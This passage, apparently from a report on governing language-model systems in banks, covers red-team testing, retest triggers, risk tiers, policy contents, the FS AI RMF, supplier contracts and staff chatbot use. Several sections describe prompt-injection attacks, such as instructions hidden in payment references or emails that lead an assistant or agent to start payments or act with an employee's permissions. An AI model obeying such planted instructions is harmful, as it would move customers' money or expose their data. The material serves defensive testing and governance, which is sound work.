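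Suppliers may also change a model without telling the bank. Some let customers stay on a fixed version, but only until the supplier retires it. A bank can look for unannounced changes by running the same 300 attacks every week. If six normally succeed and one week 18 do, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank needs to add new attacks from time to time, because a model can become resistant to familiar wording without becoming safer.

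### Testers who report to the builders

The assistant's developers should attack it themselves before launch, while faults are still easy to fix. But their results are weak evidence for approving it, because a team whose bonus depends on the launch date may stop testing once it gets a reassuring result, or choose attacks that its filter already catches.

The Federal Reserve warns in SR 26-2 of misaligned incentives between the groups that develop and validate models. AIUC proposed to the Financial Stability Board that the business unit that owns an AI system assess it first, and that an independent second line then validate it. AIUC insures AI systems, so it has an interest in such assessments.

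For the customer assistant, the second group of testers should choose its own attacks, have direct access to the test system and report to the head of risk. Hiring an outside firm does not guarantee these conditions. In the Standard Chartered test, the bank's own staff ran the email tool and sent the outputs to PwC. This can work for a fixed set of test cases, but red teamers need to see each reply before deciding what to try next. An outside firm may also depend on the builders for its next contract.

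### When to test again

Under the OCC's framework, a bank may reassess a use of AI after a material change, Morrison Foerster notes. For a language model, a change that looks minor to an engineer can be material:

| Change | Why old results may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Resistance to attacks can fall as well as rise |
| New system prompt or filter | A repair for one attack can open the way for another |
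| New tool, or a higher payment limit | The same attack can do more harm |
| New source of text, such as customers' emails | Different people can now insert instructions |
| New purpose or group of users | The original scope may leave out important goals |
| Different sampling settings | The model may choose riskier answers |
| New attack, or an incident at another bank | The earlier test did not include it |

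Dimino and colleagues measured how attack success varies with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks the next token. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the attack success rate on Nemotron Nano 9B from 79.1% to 84.1%. The same increase slightly lowered the rate on Qwen3-8B, so a bank can't assume that a lower temperature is safer.

More capable models can also make attacks more likely to succeed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of web-browsing agents in which attacks partly succeeded up to 86% of the time. The agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted because they lacked the skill, which the test's creators called "security by incompetence". If a bank's agent resists attacks for this reason, a more capable model may carry them out.

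Only some changes need another three-week exercise. After a small edit to the system prompt, engineers could rerun the automated attacks overnight. A new payment function should get new manual testing. The bank also needs to schedule full tests regularly, because criminals' methods change even when its system does not.

### Whether red teaming gives false comfort

Sceptics can point out that a successful defence in a test often means little, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks. A bank's red team has a few weeks, while criminals have as long as they like. Managers may also remember the reassuring test result, forget the list of things nobody tested, and give the assistant more authority than they would have without the test.

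Red teaming finds faults that other methods would miss. A check of 2,000 honest questions about fees would not have shown that a false transaction line can cause a customer to lose a car. A successful attack proves that a fault exists, but failed attacks do not prove that none remain, so a bank should not relax a payment limit on the grounds that testers failed to get past the model.

The bank can get firmer assurance about unforeseen attacks by replacing the model with a simple program in part of the test. The program sends the payment system whatever requests an attacker in full control of the model might send: a stranger's account number, another customer's identity, a payment of $51 without approval, or fifty payments in a minute. The testers then check that the payment system rejects each one. A payment request has few fields, so they can test the limits far more thoroughly than they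 could test the wording of every possible message. Limits that hold in this test should also hold against prompt injections that nobody has written yet.

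## What the written policy contains

Once a bank has decided on limits, tests and records for its language models, it can set them out in one written policy. The policy needs eight parts:

- an inventory of systems
- permitted and forbidden uses
- risk tiers
- minimum controls for each tier
- approval gates, the points at which someone can stop a project
- a named owner for each system
- exceptions, each with an end date
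- the evidence that staff must keep

### The inventory

The inventory lists every system that uses a language model. Under the OCC's examiner framework, a bank's inventory may link each system's limits to its owner, the origin of the model, its autonomy, its monitoring and its backup arrangements, according to Morrison Foerster. The entry for the customer assistant might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
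|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer logged-in customers' questions and start payments they request |
| Forbidden uses | Investment advice, credit decisions, adding or changing payees |
| Owner | Head of retail payments |
| Model | Rented, fixed at one version, reached through a cloud company |
| Data it can read | The customer's own transactions and saved payees, help pages |
| Actions without confirmation | Payments to saved payees, up to $50 each and $150 a day |
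| Tier | High |
| Last full test | Date, results and unrepaired faults |
| Fallback | Payment function off, with payment requests sent to the app |

A bank can acquire AI systems without buying them. For example, a document storage supplier may add a summarising assistant in a routine update, and the managers who use the software may not realise it contains a language model. Asking managers what they use will therefore miss some systems, so the bank should also check cloud bills and network traffic, and ask existing suppliers which AI features they have added.

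The policy needs to specify whether unlisted uses are allowed. If it names only forbidden uses, staff may assume that everything else is allowed, including uses nobody considered. For systems that can reach money or customer records, forbidding any use not listed in the inventory is safer. A tool that helps staff draft internal emails can have broad permission with a few exceptions.

### Sorting systems into tiers

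The OCC's framework includes an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. According to the OCC, a bank may classify a system by its potential consequences, transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. Transfer of agency is how far the bank has handed a decision or action to the system. Morrison Foerster notes that other relevant factors include how well staff can explain an output and how broad the system's permissions are.

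A bank that ranked its systems by sophistication might spend its testing budget on a drafting tool that uses the most capable model available and neglect a customer assistant that runs on a small, cheap one.

The framework sets no standard for banks, so a bank can define its own tiers. It could start with the harm a failure would cause, move a system up a tier if it acts without anyone's approval, and move it down a tier if an effective check covers every output. Averaging scores would be simpler but can hide a serious risk. A system that scores 5 for consequences, 3 for agency and 1 for lack of oversight has the same average as one that scores 3 on all three.

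| System | If it fails | What it does by itself | Who or what checks it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer assistant | Stolen money, leaked data, false promises | Starts small payments | The customer approves larger payments, and staff supervise | High |
| Loan-file reader that only extracts figures | Bad loans, unfair refusals | Fills in a form | Software compares figures with outside records, and staff examine mismatches | Medium |
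| Staff drafting tool | A poor draft | Nothing | An employee edits every draft | Low |

The loan-file reader would move to the high tier if it recommended approval or refusal, or if the lender stopped checking its figures against outside records. A cautious lender might put it there even without these changes, in line with the Singapore banks' handbook. The drafting tool would move up if the bank let it send emails or search customer records.

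The bank then sets minimum controls. Earlier sections explain how each of these works:

| Control | Staff drafting tool | Loan-file reader | Customer assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Text the employee supplies, without customer records | One loan file at a time | The logged-in customer's records |
| Limits outside the model | No tools | Typed fields only | Saved payees, payment limits, separate confirmation screen |
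| Checks on outputs | Employee reads the draft | Outside records, plus a random sample | Personal-data scan, comparison with sources, advice filter |
| Tests before launch | Short in-house trial | Accuracy, hidden instructions, fairness | Independent red teaming, direct tests of payment limits |
| Main records | Who used it and when | Source page, extracted figure, corrections | Full text for 90 days, then a smaller record |
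| Who approves it | Department head | Head of credit risk | Bank's risk committee |

A threat model may show that a particular system needs more than its tier's minimum requirements. For example, a drafting tool that reads emails from outside the bank needs to be tested with emails that contain hidden instructions, even if an employee edits every draft.

### Gates, owners and exceptions

An approval gate is a point at which someone outside the project can stop it. A bank might have gates before it buys or builds a system, before the system receives real customer data, before launch and before any material change. Stopping a project costs the least before purchase. If a supplier insists on training its models on customers' messages, for example, the bank should find out before it signs the contract and connects its account database.

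Each gate needs a passing mark that the bank sets before testing. For the customer assistant, the launch gate might require that the payment system reject every forbidden request in a test. A project team that chooses the mark after seeing the results can pick one that its system already meets.

Each system's owner should be a bank employee, even when a supplier runs the whole system, because the bank cannot order a supplier's employee to accept or reject a risk. The owner also needs a deputy who can switch the system off. If an owner leaves and the bank doesn't name a replacement in the inventory, alerts may go to a mailbox nobody reads.

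No policy fits every case, so someone must be able to grant exceptions. Suppose testers find that the assistant's logs omit rejected payment requests and fixing them will take six weeks, but the head of retail payments wants to launch anyway. The risk committee could grant a 60-day exception on condition that the payment function stays off and that the assistant goes offline on day 61 if the logs still don't work.

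For each exception to the policy, the committee should record the reason, the extra safeguard and the end date. Morrison Foerster lists control exceptions among the matters a bank may report internally. If managers keep renewing the same exception, they have in effect changed the policy, and the people who approve the policy should decide whether to accept that change.

### The FS AI RMF

A bank can base its list of controls on the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework (FS AI RMF), a voluntary set of 230 control objectives, each describing something an organisation should achieve. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations, publishes it. More than 100 financial organisations helped to write it, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG also contributed, and sells help with using it.

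The US Treasury released the framework on February 19, 2026, according to *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* by Mushahwar and Rippe (2026), two lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler. The framework adapts NIST's general AI framework from 2023 and keeps its four functions. KPMG counts 81 objectives under Govern (rules and responsibilities), 47 under Map (understanding each system and its setting), 59 under Measure (testing and assessment) and 43 under Manage (acting on the risks).

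An organisation begins with a questionnaire about six matters: business impact, governance, how it deploys AI, its use of outside AI, its goals and the sensitivity of its data. The answers place it in one of four adoption stages:

| Stage | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|
| Initial | No AI in critical functions or business decisions |
| Minimal | Non-critical tasks, with no customer-facing use or sensitive data |
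| Evolving | AI affects some outcomes but not critical business decisions |
| Embedded | AI acts autonomously in critical functions or on sensitive data |

The number of objectives rises from 21 at the initial stage to all 230 at the embedded stage. Because the stage describes the whole organisation, it is a rough guide to any one system. A small bank that rents a customer assistant no longer fits the minimal stage, even if it uses no other AI. A large bank at the embedded stage still has to decide how strictly to apply the objectives to its drafting tool. Tiers for individual systems help with that decision.

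A separate reference guide of more than 400 pages gives five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective, or 1,150 controls and 920 examples in total. KPMG stresses that following the examples does not guarantee that a bank will satisfy a regulator or auditor.

KPMG's framework lists SR 11-7 among its main references, and the federal agencies replaced that guidance two months after the framework came out. The controls may still be sensible, but a bank should not cite SR 11-7 to justify them.

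### From objectives to working controls

Objective GV-1.1.1 requires an organisation to identify the laws, contracts and industry requirements that apply to its AI, build them into its policies and operations, and keep them up to date. For the loan-file reader, a lender could keep a table that links each legal duty to a control and an owner. When the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in 2026, the owner would have recorded the change, checked which state laws and housing rules still applied, and asked the head of credit risk whether to continue the fairness tests. The lender would have kept the dated decision as evidence that it met the objective.

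Adversarial testing falls under NIST's Measure 2.7, which covers evaluating a system's security and resilience. A bank could meet this for the customer assistant by requiring a red-team report before launch and again whenever the assistant gets a new tool or source of text. The evidence would be the full report and the retest results, because the owner could not learn from a certificate marked only "passed" whether anyone had tried an attack through a payment reference.

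Mushahwar and Rippe say the framework covers data lineage, documentation of training data and removal of identifying details. They recommend labelling sensitive data when it arrives and automatically testing before each release whether a model has memorised customers' details. If a bank fine-tunes the assistant on old chats, its release software could run the canary test and block installation of any model whose exposure exceeds a set limit. The software's log would show the test result and any blocked installation.

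The framework's monitoring objectives include detecting drift, a change in performance over time. If the loan-file reader normally gets 3% of incomes wrong and staff check 200 files a week, they would expect to find about six errors. Even without drift, a week with 12 or more errors would occur by chance about once a year, so 12 is a reasonable point at which to investigate. The evidence would be the weekly counts and a note of what staff did when the count reached 12.

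### Suppliers and contract terms

The main US federal guidance on suppliers began as the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Proposed Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2021), and the agencies issued the final version in June 2023. It covers the whole relationship, from planning, due diligence and contract negotiation to ongoing monitoring and termination. A bank that hands work to a supplier remains responsible for ensuring that it is done safely and legally. The guidance does not have the force of law. It applies to suppliers of every kind, so unlike SR 26-2, it has no gap for generative AI.

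SR 26-2 still offers some useful advice on suppliers' models. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a bank should validate them, monitor them and document any changes it makes for its own use. These steps also suit a language model rented from a supplier.

Several contract terms matter especially for language models:

| Subject | What the bank should ask for | What can happen without it |
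|---|---|---|
| Training on bank data | No training on prompts, documents, outputs or feedback, and a deletion date | The supplier trains on customers' messages to "improve its services" |
| Model changes | A fixed version and 90 days' notice before its retirement | Test results stop applying without the bank's knowledge |
| Right to test | Written permission for adversarial tests | The supplier suspends the bank's account during a test |
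| Subcontractors | A current list, notice of additions and equal duties for each | Customer data reaches a company the bank has never assessed |
| Incidents | Prompt notice of breaches and newly discovered attacks | The bank learns of a weakness from the press |
| Exit | Return and deletion of data, and continued service during the move | The bank stays with an unsafe supplier because it can't leave quickly |

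The notice period should allow enough time for testing. If a bank needs three weeks for red teaming, two for repairs, one for retests and one for approval, it needs 49 days. With 30 days' notice, it would have to run the new model before finishing this work or switch the assistant off. The clause should also cover changes that leave the version number the same. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework*, from a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance, points out that a supplier can alter a model's behaviour by changing its system prompt.

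A bank may rent a chatbot from one company, which runs a second company's model on a third company's computers. If the bank's backup chatbot comes from a different company but uses the same model, a fault in that model can disable both. The OCC's 2017 *Supplemental Examination Procedures for Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships* direct examiners to look for reliance on a single supplier and to ask whether the bank's inventory identifies subcontractors and services that store its data. A bank can add the underlying model to that inventory.

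An exit clause is of limited use to a bank that has fine-tuned a closed model, because the supplier will rarely hand over the weights. The bank should keep its own copies of the training examples, system prompts and test attacks so that it can adapt another supplier's model and compare it with the original.

### Staff use of public chatbots

Employees can also use chatbots that the bank never bought. A loan officer who pastes an applicant's tax return into a free chatbot to draft a memo has sent it to a company that has no contract with the bank to protect the data. The company may keep the text or train on it, and the bank has no log of what the loan officer sent. If the loan officer also asks whether to approve the loan, an untested model may influence a credit decision without anyone else knowing.

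In early 2023, JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks restricted their staff's use of ChatGPT. Samsung banned such tools on company devices that spring, after engineers uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT. Employees who find the tools useful can get around a ban by using their own phones, where the bank can't see what they type. A ban therefore works better if the bank also offers an approved tool that does the same job.

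The rule can be short. Staff may use public chatbots for public information, such as how a spreadsheet formula works. They may not enter customer data, passwords, unpublished results or anything about suspicious activity reports, and they may not use the answers to make decisions about customers. They may not give a public agent access to their work email or browser, because an instruction hidden in a message could make the agent act with their permissions.

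The bank can block uploads to unapproved services on its own devices. It should also make mistakes easy to report, because the privacy team may be able to ask the supplier to delete a document if it learns of the upload the same day. Employees who expect to be fired for a mistake have a strong reason not to report it.

### What a small bank can do

A community bank that buys all its technology usually can't retrain a model or negotiate special terms with its developer. OCC (2020) covered limited negotiating power in a set of questions and answers on suppliers. The 2023 guidance advises a bank in that position to understand what it couldn't obtain, decide whether it can accept the remaining risk, and consider using another supplier or negotiating as part of a group.

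A bank's most effective choice may be which functions to switch on. Suppose a bank with 80 employees rents a customer assistant from the company that runs its account software. If the assistant can read balances but can't start payments, an injected instruction can't trigger a payment through it, and customers can still pay through the ordinary app. The bank can also ask the supplier to enforce payment limits in the account software. Google's security framework for AI classes output checks as a control that both buyers and creators of a model can apply.

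The bank can ask the supplier for a recent independent test report that lists the attacks used and the number of attempts. It can also hide 20 instructions in invented payment references and check whether the system follows any of them. One success would be enough to delay the launch. If all 20 fail, the result proves little, because the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Banks with the same supplier could share the cost of a larger test and then check only their own settings.

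The written policy for such a bank might take up four pages and contain an inventory, a list of forbidden uses, a rule on public chatbots and the name of the person who can switch each system off. Examiners have some room to accept a policy this short. Newsroom America reports that, under the OCC's framework, they should tailor examinations of community banks to each bank's size, complexity and risk. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the OCC has also confirmed that community banks do not need to validate their models every year.

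### Do long control lists improve security?

A bank could document all 230 objectives and still run an assistant that sends payments to strangers. In the British survey, many more firms had AI policies than monitored their systems. Documentation can also take time away from testing. If each objective took ten hours a year to document, the 2,300 hours would be enough for about five red-team exercises like the one described earlier, each taking four people three weeks.

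Federal regulators share some of this concern. The rule that the OCC and FDIC completed in 2026 is meant to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Mushahwar and Rippe had predicted in February that examiners would adopt the FS AI RMF's structure for their reviews. That now looks less likely for federal examiners, though state examiners may still find the structure useful.

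A bank needs some records for its own protection. If a supplier announces that someone has tampered with a model, the inventory shows which systems use it, and the list of owners shows whom to call. These records matter more under the new federal rule, which leaves banks with more responsibility for risks that examiners no longer formally criticise (Sanneh, 2026, *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks*).

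Much of the remaining evidence can come from system records. Mushahwar and Rippe consider a system log stronger evidence than a policy binder. For the customer assistant, the payment system's record of rejected requests is better evidence that the payee limit works than a manager's signed statement, which shows only what the manager believes. KPMG advises organisations to weigh the value of evidence against the cost of producing it.

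A bank can apply that advice by asking who would use each document and for what decision. If nobody can answer and no law requires the document, staff can stop producing it and use the time to test a few controls each month by trying to break them. No published study appears to compare security incidents at banks that follow the FS AI RMF with those at other banks, so these tests are the best evidence a bank has that its controls work.
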